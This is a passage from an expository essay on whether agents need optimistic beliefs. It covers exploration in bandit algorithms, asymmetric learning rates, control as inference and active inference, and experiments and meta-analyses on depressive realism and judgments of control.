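| 2 | *b* | 0 |
| 3 | 0.99*a* + 0.02*b* | 0.99 |

Options 1 and 3 give almost the same reward, so telling them apart by trying them takes a very long time. Option 3 beats option 1 only if *b* is more than half of *a*, and *b* is the reward from option 2. A modest number of trials of option 2 therefore shows which is better, even though its reward is zero.

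An optimistic agent stops choosing option 2 once it is confident that *b* is below 1, because option 2 then can't be the best. It still doesn't know whether *b* is below 0.5, so it has to use the slow comparison. Thompson sampling has the same problem, since it picks an option only when a random draw ranks that option highest. In this example, option 2 lets the best possible rule's shortfall grow 25 times more slowly than it could without that option. Lattimore and Szepesvári prove that no algorithm based on either principle reaches the best long-run rate in linear bandits generally, and that such algorithms can be arbitrarily far from it. They add that both principles come close to the best possible worst-case performance.

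Other algorithms do better on this kind of problem. *Information-directed sampling* weighs the expected loss from each option against the information that option would provide. *Indexed Minimum Empirical Divergence-Based Algorithms for Linear Bandits* (2024) simulated the same example and found that its own algorithms did much better than both the upper-confidence-bound rule and Thompson sampling, and that one of them did about as well as information-directed sampling. When an agent picks option 2 to gain information, it correctly expects a poor payoff.

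Optimism is an even worse guide when an agent has to learn from a fixed set of data and can't try anything, like a hospital choosing a treatment from old records. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) has a section on such learning called "The Pessimism Principle". Suppose the hospital has records of one treatment that cured 60% of 900 patients, and of twenty others that each cure half of all patients but were given to only four patients each. There is a 72% chance that at least one of the twenty cured all four. It would look better than the treatment given to 900 patients, and a bonus for uncertainty would make it look better still. In a bandit problem, the agent would discover the mistake in the next few trials, but here it can't run any. If it used a pessimistic rule, which subtracts an amount for uncertainty, it would choose the treatment with the 900 patients.

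An accurate agent can reach the same decision without pessimism if it knows enough about treatments in general. If its earlier experience is equivalent to seeing a hundred patients, half of them cured, four cures out of four will raise its estimate only to 52%. Pessimism is useful to an agent that has no such background knowledge, or doesn't trust it. The same lack of data gives an option a bonus in one setting and a penalty in the other, so neither adjustment can be an accurate belief about how good the option is.

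### Learning more from good surprises

Exploration bonuses leave an agent's estimates alone. Asymmetric updating changes them. As in Rosenberg and Eldar's simulations, the agent uses a higher learning rate for pleasant surprises than for unpleasant ones. Let the rates be 0.3 and 0.1, and take an option that pays 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0. If the agent's current estimate is *Q*, a win raises it by 0.3(1 − *Q*) and a loss lowers it by 0.1*Q*. The rises and falls balance on average when

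*p* × 0.3(1 − *Q*) = (1 − *p*) × 0.1*Q*

so the estimate settles around

*Q* = 0.3*p* / (0.3*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*))

With equal learning rates, it would settle around *p* itself. The next table compares the optimistic agent with a pessimistic one, which has the two rates swapped.

| True chance of paying | Optimistic estimate | Pessimistic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
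| *Gap between these two* | *0.18* | *0.04* |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| *Gap between these two* | *0.04* | *0.18* |

The optimist overrates every option, but by different amounts, so it sees poor options as further apart than they are and good ones as closer together. A wider gap helps an agent whose choices are partly random but favour the better-looking option more as the gap grows. Under one standard choice rule, an agent that picks the better of two options 73% of the time when it sees the true gap of 0.1 would pick it 86% of the time if the gap looked like 0.18, and 60% if it looked like 0.04.

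In experiments, people often show a higher learning rate for good outcomes than for bad ones, and Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2024), in *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*, asked whether evolution would favour this difference. They simulated populations of 1,000 agents, each of which made 160 choices between two options and saw only the result of the option it chose. Agents varied in their learning rates for good and bad surprises, in how randomly they chose, and in their tendency to repeat or avoid earlier choices. In each generation, the top 5% of agents, ranked by how often they picked the better option, left two descendants each, and the bottom 5% left none. Hoxha and colleagues ran each simulation for 200 generations and repeated it 100 times.

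| Environment | Chances of reward | Runs that ended with an optimistic asymmetry |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5% and 95% | 100% |
| Medium | 25% and 75% | 100% |
| Difficult | 45% and 55% | 100% |
| Poor | 5% and 55% | 100% |
| Rich | 45% and 95% | 36% |

In the rich environment, the other 64% of runs ended with a pessimistic asymmetry. Hoxha and colleagues explain that agents generally do better by learning more from the rarer kind of result. Where most choices bring a reward, losses are more informative. All runs also ended with a pessimistic asymmetry when the two options swapped places 31 times in the 160 choices, because an agent then needs to notice quickly that its preferred option has stopped bringing rewards. With a single swap, between 84% and 100% of runs ended with an optimistic asymmetry, depending on how the swap was timed.

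The gaps between settled estimates explain only part of this. With learning rates of 0.3 for better-than-expected outcomes and 0.1 for worse ones, the estimates for options rewarded 25% and 75% of the time settle at 0.5 and 0.9. That gap of 0.4 is smaller than the true gap of 0.5, and reversing the rates also gives 0.4, yet every run in that environment ended in optimism. In the rich environment, the same calculation gives the optimist a gap of 0.27 and the pessimist a gap of 0.65, but more than a third of runs still ended in optimism.

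So optimism must help in some other way too, probably while the agent is still learning. Hoxha and colleagues call the benefit noise cancellation. An optimistic agent that has found the better option hardly lowers its estimate after a run of bad luck, so it keeps choosing that option. In most of the stable environments, the agent had only 20 choices with each pair of options, so its estimates had little time to settle.

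These simulations are stronger evidence for optimism than the exploration algorithms are, because accurate updaters competed and lost. Letting the agents evolve to choose less randomly didn't by itself remove the asymmetry. However, every agent had to learn with two fixed rates. A fixed rate keeps an estimate fluctuating indefinitely, because each new result counts as much as the first did. The simulations didn't include an agent that counted its wins and losses, which could have given each new result less weight as the evidence built up. Such an agent would settle on the true chance of reward and stop overreacting to bad luck.

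The task also suited biased estimates unusually well, because an agent only had to know which of two options was better, not how much each was worth. If the agent could have taken a sure payment of 0.2 instead, the optimist in the earlier table would have refused it in favor of a gamble that pays 0.1 on average, because it values that gamble at 0.25. An agent that knew its own learning rates could use the formula to work back from 0.25 to the true average of 0.1, and take the payment. It would then use its asymmetric learning rates to choose between gambles, and the corrected estimate to decide whether to gamble at all. Because the best learning rates varied widely between environments, Hoxha and colleagues suggest building agents that adjust their rates to their surroundings.

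### Planning by assuming success

Most planning algorithms estimate the average reward of each course of action and pick the one with the highest estimate. *Control as inference* instead assumes that things have gone well and works out what the agent most probably did. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) explains that this lets programmers make plans using the many existing tools of statistical inference.

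The method gives each trajectory, meaning each possible sequence of actions and events, the weight

weight = probability of the trajectory × exp(total reward)

If rewards are never above zero, exp(reward) lies between 0 and 1 and can serve as the probability that a trajectory counts as a success. For example, an agent might choose between a safe act, which always scores −2, and a risky act, which scores 0 or −6 with equal chance. Before the inference, both acts are equally likely.

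| What happens | Chance, given the act | Score | exp(score) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe act | 1 | −2 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| Risky act goes well | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Risky act goes badly | 0.5 | −6 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

The risky act scores −3 on average, so the safe act is better. But trajectories with the risky act have 0.501 of the total weight of 0.637, so exact inference picks the risky act 79% of the time. Nearly all of that 0.501 comes from the case where the act goes well. If the agent treats the result of the inference as a forecast, it believes the risky act will go well with probability 0.998, although the real probability is 0.5.

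Someone who hears that a gambler came home happy can reasonably conclude that the gambler won. The error is expecting the next gambler to win as well. Levine describes the method as assuming that the agent can influence how the world responds as well as what it does itself. In the example, the agent in effect believes that it will be lucky because it wants to be, which psychologists would call an illusion of control in a person.

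Levine's correction keeps the real probabilities of what follows each action (the true dynamics) fixed and lets the inference adjust only the agent's choices. It looks for the choice probabilities that bring the agent's trajectories closest to the success-weighted ones. In the example, each act gets a weight of exp(average score), which is 0.135 for the safe act and 0.050 for the risky one. The agent now picks the risky act 27% of the time, and the inference uses the true probability of one half that the act goes well.

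The corrected agent still picks the worse act fairly often because the method gives some weight to random behaviour, which helps with exploration. Multiplying every score by five increases the weight of reward relative to randomness. The corrected agent then picks the risky act less than 1% of the time, while the uncorrected one picks it more than 99.9% of the time. The two methods agree when the environment has no randomness, because there is no luck to misjudge.

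Researchers still have to guard against this error. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, call it optimistic inference and describe a 2024 correction by Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues. The correction is based on the fact that an agent can't manipulate the noise in its environment. An agent that learned only from records of successful attempts could make the same mistake. The optimism here is a side effect of a convenient method, and an accurate agent does better without it.

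### Active inference

Active inference, a theory of the brain and behaviour developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others, ties action to optimism much more closely. It holds that agents act to make their observations match their predictions. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* (Fisher and Hohwy, 2024) gives the example of predicting that you will be drinking coffee when your hand is empty. The prediction is wrong, so you look around the kitchen until it comes true.

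*On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge et al., 2020) compares the two approaches mathematically. Control as inference adds a separate variable for success, so the agent's model of the world can stay unbiased. Active inference has no such variable and instead puts the goals into the model, which then "preferentially predicts our preferences being fulfilled".

Fisher and Hohwy argue that this makes optimism fundamental to being an agent. An organism survives only by keeping itself within a narrow range of conditions, such as a certain body temperature, which it does by acting on a model that predicts it will be in them. The model's most basic belief is "I exist". But disorder tends to increase, every success is temporary, and every organism eventually dies, so the evidence should make an agent pessimistic. Since it instead acts as if the world will keep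 offering it chances to survive, Fisher and Hohwy conclude that "agents are optimistic if they exist". They suggest that the same may hold for artificial agents that learn. They also quote earlier work on the theory that describes this optimism bias as "necessary", which is as close as anyone in this literature comes to saying that agents can't function without it.

The argument mixes up short-term and long-term expectations. A healthy fox that expects to be alive tomorrow is almost certainly right, and its death in a few years won't make that expectation too optimistic. Every day, an agent can act on accurate expectations about the next day without believing it will live forever.

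Fisher and Hohwy also say that the bias may not be irrational, since it may reflect a "cost function" under which missed opportunities are worse than wasted attempts. If so, an agent can have that cost function and still estimate probabilities accurately. Accuracy might help because, as they note, optimism does harm in environments that offer few good outcomes, and an agent with accurate beliefs could tell which environment it was in.

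Fisher, Whyte and Hohwy (2025) distinguish two meanings of optimism in *An Active Inference Model of the Optimism Bias*. An agent has a "generic" optimism bias when it chooses plans believing that the best one will bring about what it prefers. Under active inference, all agents have this bias. A "specific" optimism bias is optimism bias in the usual sense, and agents can have more or less of it.

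The generic bias need not involve any wrong forecast. Active inference agents compare plans using a quantity called expected free energy. Part of it, called risk, measures how far the outcomes an agent expects from a plan differ from those it prefers, with both expressed as probabilities. For instance, an agent that wants coffee might have a preference distribution with 90% on coffee. If it expects a 60% chance of coffee from walking to a café and a 5% chance from staying at home, the risk is 0.31 for the café and 1.99 for home, so it goes to the café. It still expects only a 60% chance of coffee there, because the 90% describes what it wants.

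Fisher and colleagues model optimism bias as an agent's "optimism level", the probability it gives to being in an "optimistic" state, in which it expects good outcomes. In one simulation, agents began at 0.8 and went through five years of 52 events each. The more unpleasant events they met, the less optimistic they became. In another, the difference between how much agents updated on good news and on bad news was greatest at an optimism level of 0.9.

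In the simulation relevant to action, agents played 60 rounds in which they could pull a lever that won or lost $4, pull one that won or lost $1, or sit out. The $4 lever paid best overall. The agent with an optimism level of 0.7 won the most because it settled on that lever after a few rounds and kept pulling it despite losses. The agent at 0.1 tried both levers, lost some money and sat out the remaining rounds. Very optimistic agents also did worse than the one at 0.7.

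These results show that pessimism reduces winnings when the odds are good, as Fisher and colleagues acknowledge they were here, but not that optimism beats accuracy. If the $4 lever really was the best choice on average, an agent that knew the true odds would pull it every time, and no degree of optimism could improve on that except by luck. The agent at 0.7 may have done best because its expectations were closest to the truth. The game was also short enough that chance alone would typically move an agent's winnings on the $4 lever by about $30 in either direction. Fisher and colleagues haven't yet fitted the model to data from people.

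### Can a belief also be a desire?

Some critics think active inference goes wrong earlier, when it uses predictions in place of desires. *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020) distinguishes beliefs, which should change to fit the world, from desires, which lead the agent to change the world to fit them. According to active inference, if I want to pick up a mug, my brain predicts that my hand is already on it. For the prediction to move my hand, my brain has to give it a lot of weight and give little weight to the sensations that contradict it. Otherwise I would conclude that my hand is by my side.

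Yon and colleagues object that the more weight a prediction gets over the evidence, the less it can serve as a belief about where the hand is. Yet people track their movements as they make them, and they correct a reach partway through if something disturbs it. They seem to represent where the hand is and where they want it to be at the same time. *Active inference and speech motor control* raises the same difficulty for theories of speech control.

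People can also want what they don't expect to enjoy. Yon and colleagues mention drug users who expect no pleasure from a drug and still crave it, and people with obsessive-compulsive disorder who feel driven to do things they believe will have no effect. A theory with only one kind of mental state can't easily describe these cases.

In defence of the theory, Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024) propose in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing* that the brain prioritises certain predictions, called "first priors", and that these supply the motivation. This could explain why only some predictions lead to action, but an agent would still need a separate estimate of whether the evidence can change. Yon and colleagues themselves point to versions of the theory that separate predictions about the state of the world from predictions about possible actions. They would welcome a version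 that treated these as beliefs and desires, although this would mean giving up the idea that one kind of state explains everything.

Which side is right about the brain matters less for the question of optimism. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that active inference is in principle equivalent to some forms of reinforcement learning that reward an agent for gaining information. They say they chose it partly for convenience. An engineer can therefore get the same behaviour from an agent that stores its goals and forecasts separately. A person's second decision can again show whether a prediction is a goal or a forecast. Someone who sets off for the café "predicting" coffee, but takes a flask in case it is closed, hasn't overestimated the chance that it will be open.

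## Laboratory experiments on depression and judgments of control

Algorithms can act well without overrating their chances, but people may not be able to. The best-known evidence that people need some optimism comes from the experiments that gave rise to the idea of depressive realism, in which depressed students seemed to judge more accurately than others how little control they had.

### The button and the light

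Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson ran the original experiments and published them in 1979 as *Judgment of Contingency in Depressed and Nondepressed Students*. They wanted to test the theory of learned helplessness, which holds that people become depressed after learning that nothing they do makes a difference. If the theory is right, depressed students should underestimate their control over events.

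Alloy and Abramson used the Beck Depression Inventory, a symptom questionnaire, to divide students into depressed and nondepressed groups. Students who scored about 9 or higher out of 63 counted as depressed, so most of them had low mood but not necessarily a clinical illness.

Each student worked through a series of 40 trials. On each trial she could press a button or leave it alone, and a green light then came on or stayed off. At the end she rated how much control she had over the light, from 0 for none to 100 for complete control. Alloy and Abramson compared her rating with the true figure:

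control = frequency of the light after pressing − frequency of the light after not pressing

If the light comes on 75% of the time after a press and 25% of the time without one, the student has 50 percentage points of control. If it comes on 75% of the time either way, she has none.

Over four experiments, Alloy and Abramson varied how much control students had over the light, how often it came on, and whether it meant winning or losing money. The depressed students judged their control fairly accurately throughout. The nondepressed students made errors in certain conditions.

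| Real control | Condition | Ratings by students who were not depressed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Light comes on 25% of the time | Low, as they should be |
| None | Light comes on 75% of the time | Too high |
| None | Students want the outcome | Too high |
| Some | Students don't want the outcome | Too low |

These errors look self-serving, since the students took credit for good outcomes and disowned bad ones. But someone who judges control partly by how often things go well would also give high ratings when the light comes on often, even with no wish to feel powerful. Most later experiments used the condition with a frequent light and no real control, and most rival explanations concern that condition.

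### How often people press

An athlete who performs a lucky ritual before every competition and wins 80% of the time can't tell whether she would win as often without it. *Depressive Realism* (Blanco, Matute and Vadillo, 2009) uses a similar example to argue that depressed people are "quieter" rather than wiser. Because they act less, they see more of what happens when they do nothing.

Suppose Ruth presses on 36 of 40 trials, and the light comes on 75% of the time whatever she does. She sees only four trials without a press, and there is a 26% chance that the light comes on in two or fewer of them, which would look like real control. If she had pressed on 20 trials, the chance of the light coming on in half or fewer of the other 20 would be about 1.4%.

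On average, small samples like this don't make control look greater than it is. There is also a 32% chance that the light comes on in all four of Ruth's trials without a press, which would make pressing look slightly harmful. But she can't report less than no control on a scale from 0 to 100, so only errors that overstate her control show up fully in the ratings. People also tend to give the most weight to trials in which they acted and got what they wanted. Ruth will have about 27 of those, compared with 15 for someone who presses half the time.

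To test the idea, Blanco and colleagues had 66 people do an online task. Blue flashes appeared on the screen, and participants had to try to bring each one back quickly by pressing the space bar, but the computer had fixed the timing in advance, with three-quarters of the gaps short and the rest long. The 25 participants who scored 9 or more for depression pressed on fewer trials and thought they had less control than those who scored lower. Across all participants, pressing and rated control had a modest correlation of 0.32.

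*Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect* (Blanco, Matute and Vadillo, 2012) reports two further studies by the same researchers. In the first, 49 students did the flash task. Students with higher depression scores pressed less often: a score one standard deviation higher went with about half a standard deviation less pressing (a standardised coefficient of −0.52). They also gave lower ratings of control (−0.27, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance). When the researchers compared students who pressed equally often, the link between depression and ratings nearly disappeared (−0.06), while pressing still predicted ratings (0.40).

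In their second study, Blanco and colleagues controlled how often people pressed by randomly assigning 198 internet users to instructions that encouraged frequent pressing or to instructions to press on half the trials. Depression scores now predicted neither how often people pressed nor how much control they thought they had (0.01). Blanco and colleagues conclude that depression affects the illusion of control by changing how often people press, so the effect disappears when the rate of pressing is fixed.

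The second study supports this explanation less than it first appears to. It had no group with the ordinary instructions, so perhaps its participants would have shown no depressive realism anyway. The difference in ratings was also small. The frequent-pressing group pressed on 65% of trials and the other group on 48%, but their average ratings were 31 and 26, a gap that could easily be chance. If pressing raises ratings as strongly as the correlation within the study suggests, the gap should have been about 6 points. The result therefore fits the explanation, but the study was too small to confirm it.

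A different experiment suggests that how often people press may not fully explain the differences between depressed and non-depressed people. Msetfi, Murphy and Kornbrot (2012), in *Dysphoric Mood States are Related to Sensitivity to Temporal Changes in Contingency*, measured what people did because they distrusted ratings. They gave 48 students two buttons and asked them to make a light flash as often as possible. One button worked on 85% of presses and the other on 15%, and the buttons swapped roles halfway through each 50-second trial. The 24 students with low mood pressed at least as often as the rest, averaging 257 presses per trial against 229. They made 50.1% of their presses on the button that was better in the second half, compared with 47.6% for the others. Since each button was better for half the time, Msetfi and colleagues interpret the more even split as greater sensitivity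 to the changing odds.

But a student who pressed the two buttons at random would also split her presses evenly. Students could get the most flashes by using only the better button at any moment. On average, the students with low mood chose it about 83% of the time, and the others about 84%. The clearer evidence in favour of the students with low mood came from trials in which the light was hidden, where they adjusted faster after the buttons swapped roles.

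### The wait between trials

In *Depressive realism and outcome density bias in contingency judgments* (Msetfi, Murphy and colleagues, 2005), the groups differed only when the waits between trials were long. During a wait, the participant doesn't press and no light comes on. The experimenter leaves this time out of the calculation, but a participant might count it as more evidence of what happens when she doesn't press.

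Suppose she presses on 20 of the 40 trials and also counts each of the 40 waits as an occasion with no press and no light.

| How often the light comes on | After pressing | After not pressing, trials only | After not pressing, with waits | Apparent control with waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of trials | 15 of 20 (75%) | 15 of 20 (75%) | 15 of 60 (25%) | 50 points |
| 25% of trials | 5 of 20 (25%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | 5 of 60 (8%) | 17 points |

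Counting the waits creates an illusion of control, which is much larger when the light comes on often. Alloy and Abramson found the same pattern in students who weren't depressed. Longer waits raise these students' ratings, but a longer session without longer waits does not. Depressed students' ratings hardly change with the length of the waits.

Msetfi and colleagues therefore suggest that depressed people take in less of the context in which they act. If so, they avoid the error because they overlook something, not because they have better judgment. The error is also fairly sensible. Someone who wonders whether calling her cat brings it home should count the hours when she didn't call and the cat didn't come. This reasoning fails in the laboratory because the participant doesn't know that the experimenter has prevented the light from coming on during a wait.

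Depressed people might ignore the waits because they spend them ruminating (dwelling on their mood and its causes). Venkatesh, Moulds and Mitchell (2018), in *Testing for Depressive Realism in a Clinically Depressed Sample*, tried to create the conditions most likely to produce the effect. They compared 39 people who were not depressed with 28 who met the criteria for clinical depression in an interview. Half of each group first spent several minutes thinking about their feelings, while the others thought about neutral things such as the layout of a classroom. Everyone then did 40 trials with 15-second waits. The light came on in 30 of the trials, whatever the participants did.

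Both groups believed they had some control. The depressed participants' ratings were a little lower, but the difference could easily have arisen by chance, and rumination, if anything, raised the ratings. All participants were told to press on some trials and not on others, and each group pressed on an average of 50% to 60% of trials. With pressing rates this similar, the activity explanation predicts no difference in ratings, while the timing explanation predicts one because the waits were long.

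Venkatesh and colleagues point out that they induced rumination before the task rather than during the waits, so they may have missed the point at which rumination matters. Their sample was also small, so the results are compatible with anything from a slight advantage for the people who weren't depressed to a large advantage for those who were.

### How people use the rating scale

Two people with the same impression of how much control they have can rate it differently. Allan, Siegel and Hannah (2007) argue in *The sad truth about depressive realism* that depressed people may be no better than others at perceiving a connection between the button and the light, but more reluctant to report one.

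For example, suppose Jonas and Karin each do one task with no control and one with 50 points of control. Both feel they have 20 points of control in the first task and 50 in the second. Jonas reports those numbers. Karin is cautious and subtracts 20 points from each.

| Real control | Jonas's rating | Karin's rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 50 | 50 | 30 |

An experimenter who used only the first task would call Karin a realist. Both tasks together show that she rates her control lower than Jonas does but distinguishes real control from none exactly as well. In forecasting, this ability is called discrimination.

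Tests of this explanation therefore need a condition in which people have real control. Alloy and Abramson included such conditions, and their depressed students were accurate in those too, which counts against the explanation. Among people with clinical depression, though, the pattern looks more like Karin's. *Depressive realism and clinical depression* (2010) reports that patients overestimated their control less than other people did when they had none, but underestimated it when they had some. They did better in the first case largely because they misjudged how often the good outcome occurred, and this error offset another, not because they understood the situation better.

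Small changes in how participants enter their responses can also make the effect appear or disappear. *Accounting for depressive realism in contingency judgments*, which tested groups of 46 and 60 students, found the effect only when participants had to choose between a "pressing" option and a "not pressing" option. Having to select "not pressing" may make people notice the trials in which they don't press more. A general ability to see the world accurately shouldn't depend on such a detail.

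### Forecasts of real events

When nobody controls the light, the most pessimistic answer is always correct, which isn't generally true in everyday life. In *Depression, Realism, and the Overconfidence Effect*, David Dunning and Amber Story (1991) asked students in two studies to predict events in their own academic and social lives and to estimate how likely each prediction was to be right. They later checked what had happened.

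Both groups were overconfident, but the depressed students were more so because their predictions came true less often. According to Dunning and Story, this was because they more often predicted that unusual things would happen, and because their optimistic predictions were less likely to come true.

Pessimists can be overconfident because the confidence here is in the prediction, not in a happy outcome. Suppose a student is 80% sure that she will drop a course this term. If only one in ten students like her does so, she is far too pessimistic about the course and far too confident in her forecast. The second habit is harder to interpret, because depressed students may have had fewer good things happen to them, in which case their mistake was not lowering their hopes enough.

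These results test the claim about agency more directly than the light task does, because people use such forecasts to decide whether to apply for a job or go to a party. PsyPost's *depression is linked to a genuine pessimistic bias* describes newer research that also suggests depressed people are pessimistic about real events rather than realistic. The psychologist Joe Maffly-Kipp, one of the researchers, says that people with many depressive symptoms tend to underestimate how likely good outcomes are in their own lives.

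### Later replications

Some replications of the light task have succeeded, including the flash experiment in 2009. Another, *Using Mobile Phones to Examine and Enhance Perceptions of Control* (Msetfi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2018), moved the task out of the laboratory. 106 students installed an app that sent them 40 alerts over about eight hours of an ordinary day. After each alert they could choose whether to press a button on the screen, and a sound followed either 25% or 75% of the time, whether or not they pressed it. Five times during the day they rated their control from −100 (pressing prevents the sound) to 100 (pressing produces it).

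Students with low depression scores gave an average rating of 14.9, and those with higher scores averaged 1.2, close to the correct answer of zero. This scale included negative numbers, so the first group's high average can't be the result of a scale that allowed only overestimates.

The evidence is still thin. The difference barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.047), and Msetfi and colleagues had fewer than the 152 participants they wanted. They also put everyone who scored above 5 on the Beck questionnaire in the mildly depressed group, so some of these students would have counted as not depressed in the 1979 study. The gap between the groups was not reliably larger when the sound was frequent. This fits Allan and colleagues' explanation, which implies that students with higher scores simply gave lower ratings, but a study of this size could easily have missed a larger gap.

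The phone study also showed that simple instructions could change the illusion in everyone. Msetfi and colleagues told some students to consider whether something constant, such as the phone network, was causing the sound, and told others to consider the places they visited during the day. A frequent sound made only the first group feel more in control. People seem to judge their own influence by comparing it with the other causes they have in mind.

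The largest of these tests, reported in *Sadder ≠ Wiser* (2022), found the opposite. Dev, Moore and colleagues registered their plans in advance and gave the light task to 246 online workers and 134 undergraduates. Participants did 40 rounds in one of three conditions. In two, they had no control, and the light came on a quarter of the time in one and three-quarters in the other. In the third, they had some control, and the light came on three-quarters of the time after a press. Participants rated their control both during the task and at the end, so Dev and colleagues could compare the final rating with the earlier ones. Participants also estimated their scores on an intelligence test, as a measure of overconfidence.

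Depression made little difference to perceived control among the undergraduates. Online workers with more symptoms overestimated their control, according to Neuroscience News' *New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People Are Just More Realistic*. That is the opposite of depressive realism, though the researchers thought anxiety might be responsible. Depression was not related to overconfidence about the intelligence test in either sample. Dev and colleagues conclude that depressive realism does not replicate.

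In Jordan News' *Sadder but wiser?*, Alloy objects that Dev and colleagues repeated only the second of the four original experiments, which had the least robust findings. This is a reasonable complaint about how far their conclusion extends, since people may overrate their control mainly over outcomes they care about, and a light on a screen isn't one. But an argument that accurate people can't function requires depressed people to perceive the world more accurately in general. Alloy herself calls that idea "too broad and general a statement" and says that the effect occurs only under certain conditions.

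Other studies also suggest that the results depend heavily on the conditions. Presson and Benassi (2003), in *Are depressive symptoms positively or negatively associated with the illusion of control?*, asked 85 female students to try to influence events by thought alone, and those with more depressive symptoms believed more strongly that they had succeeded. *Moderately More Than You Wanted to Know*, a survey of early studies on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment in which the usual pattern disappeared when someone was watching. It also cites a finding that support for depressive realism weakened as studies became more like everyday life. The phone study would be an exception to that trend.

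### Whether the illusion or the activity comes first

Even if future experiments confirm Alloy and Abramson's claim that people who aren't depressed overestimate their control over the light, this wouldn't show that the overestimate makes them active. They may press a lot because they think pressing works, as Taylor and Brown's thesis requires, or they may press a lot for some other reason and come to think it works because the light keeps coming on after they press. Depression could also separately reduce how much people press and how much control they think they have.

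In most of these experiments, people rated their control after the last trial, so the rating could not have affected how often they pressed, although a belief formed earlier might have. Repeated ratings, like those in the phone study and in Dev and colleagues' experiment, could show whether people press more after their ratings rise or give higher ratings after pressing more. A better test would be to persuade randomly chosen people that the button works and then count their presses. Blanco and colleagues ran the reverse experiment by telling people how often to press.

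Even if false confidence did increase pressing, people wouldn't need it, because pressing takes almost no effort and is worth doing if there is even a small chance that it helps. Pressing on only half the trials makes sense for someone who wants to find out whether the button works. But if the button raises the light's frequency from 25% to 75%, a person who presses on 36 of 40 trials gets about 28 lights, while one who presses on 20 gets about 20. The second person learns more about the button but gets fewer lights, much like a bandit algorithm that gives up reward by continuing to explore.

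The light task also doesn't measure persistence in the ordinary sense. Students don't have to keep working at something difficult after failing at it, and they lose nothing of value if they stop pressing.

Behavioural therapists already encourage depressed patients to do more, so that they have more chances of good experiences. Blanco and colleagues suggest that greater activity would also help patients develop "healthy optimistic illusions", because more of the good things that happen by chance would coincide with something the patient did. This assumes that the activity comes before the illusion, so the illusion might help a patient stay active but couldn't be what made the patient active initially.

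## Meta-analyses of depression and accuracy

Most of the experiments with the button and the light were small, and their results often conflicted. A meta-analysis can help by pooling many studies into one average that gives more weight to the more precise studies. Of the three meta-analyses on depression and accuracy, two support depressive realism, while the newest and by far the largest supports depressive distortion.

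### Three small averages

Moore and Fresco (2012) pooled 75 studies of many kinds of judgment, with 7,305 participants. Bujold, Henry and colleagues (2018), in *Les jugements de contingence chez les individus dépressifs et non dépressifs*, looked only at tasks like the button and the light, in which people judge how strongly one event depends on another. They found 16 usable studies with 1,167 participants. Yeung, Lam and Chan (2026), in *Depression and accuracy of judgment*, covered 130 articles and 33,043 participants.

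All three meta-analyses express the difference between depressed and non-depressed people as an effect size, which is the gap between the group averages divided by the spread of scores. But a positive effect size doesn't mean the same thing in each.

| Meta-analysis | Published effect | Meaning of a plus sign | More accurate group | Overlap between the groups | Chance that a random depressed person is more accurate than a random non-depressed one |
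|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and Fresco | −0.07 | Depressed people less realistic | Depressed | 97% | 52% |
| Bujold and colleagues | +0.14 | Depressed people more accurate | Depressed | 94% | 54% |
| Yeung and colleagues | +0.09 | Depressed people less accurate | Not depressed | 96% | 47% |

The last two columns assume that scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread. If you knew only that one of two strangers was depressed, you could guess which was the better judge only slightly more often than chance. Depression accounts for about 0.2% of the variation in accuracy, based on Yeung and colleagues' figure.

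Moore and Fresco also compared each group's judgments with the right answers. Both groups had positive illusions on average, but those of the depressed participants were smaller (0.14, compared with 0.29 for the others). These figures measure each group's distance from the truth, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give −0.07.

Even an average bias of zero wouldn't have made depressed people accurate. Suppose four depressed students misjudge their exam marks by +20, +10, −10 and −20 points, while four other students each guess 5 points too high. The depressed students' errors average zero, but each of them is further from their actual mark than any of the other students.

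Bujold and colleagues' average is the least secure of the three. The plausible range runs from 0.03 to 0.26, and the largest effect, 1.10, comes from Blanco and colleagues' 2009 experiment with the flashes. Without it, the average would be about 0.12. Bujold and colleagues also seem to have counted repeated judgments by the same people as separate evidence. They give one source with 204 participants a margin of error that would suit about 1,700, so the true range is probably wider. A standard correction for missing studies raised the average to 0.20, but such corrections are unreliable with only 16 studies. Dev and colleagues' failed replication, with 380 participants, came too late to include.

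### Where each group does better

An average near zero can hide larger differences that cancel out. Bujold and colleagues found that the result depended on how much control people really had.

| Real control | Effect (plus means depressed people are more accurate) | Number of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 62 |
| 20% or 25% | 0.32 | 9 |
| 40% to 60% | 0.13 | 54 |
| 75% or 100% | −0.30 | 7 |

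The negative figure for high control comes from few comparisons and, taken alone, could be due to chance, but it differs reliably from the others. Allan and colleagues suggest that depressed people are just more reluctant to report control, which would predict such a reversal. If they are right, the overall average depends on which conditions researchers choose. Giving equal weight to tasks with no control and tasks with high control would produce an average of −0.04, slightly in favour of people who aren't depressed.

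Depressed people also did better when someone else was in the room (0.22) but not when participants were alone (−0.05), though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. If the difference is real, non-depressed people may display some of their extra confidence only to impress others, and may not act on it when alone.

Yeung and colleagues found that realism was more likely when people judged their control, when the task concerned themselves, and when it needed complex analysis. Distortion was more likely when the task was simple, when it didn't concern themselves, and when the social information was ambiguous. Asia Research News' *Lingnan University joint study shows that a depressive mood may encourage sound judgment* reports, for example, that depressed people did worse at recognising what strangers in audio and video clips were feeling, but better at the complex task of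 telling which speakers in videos were lying.

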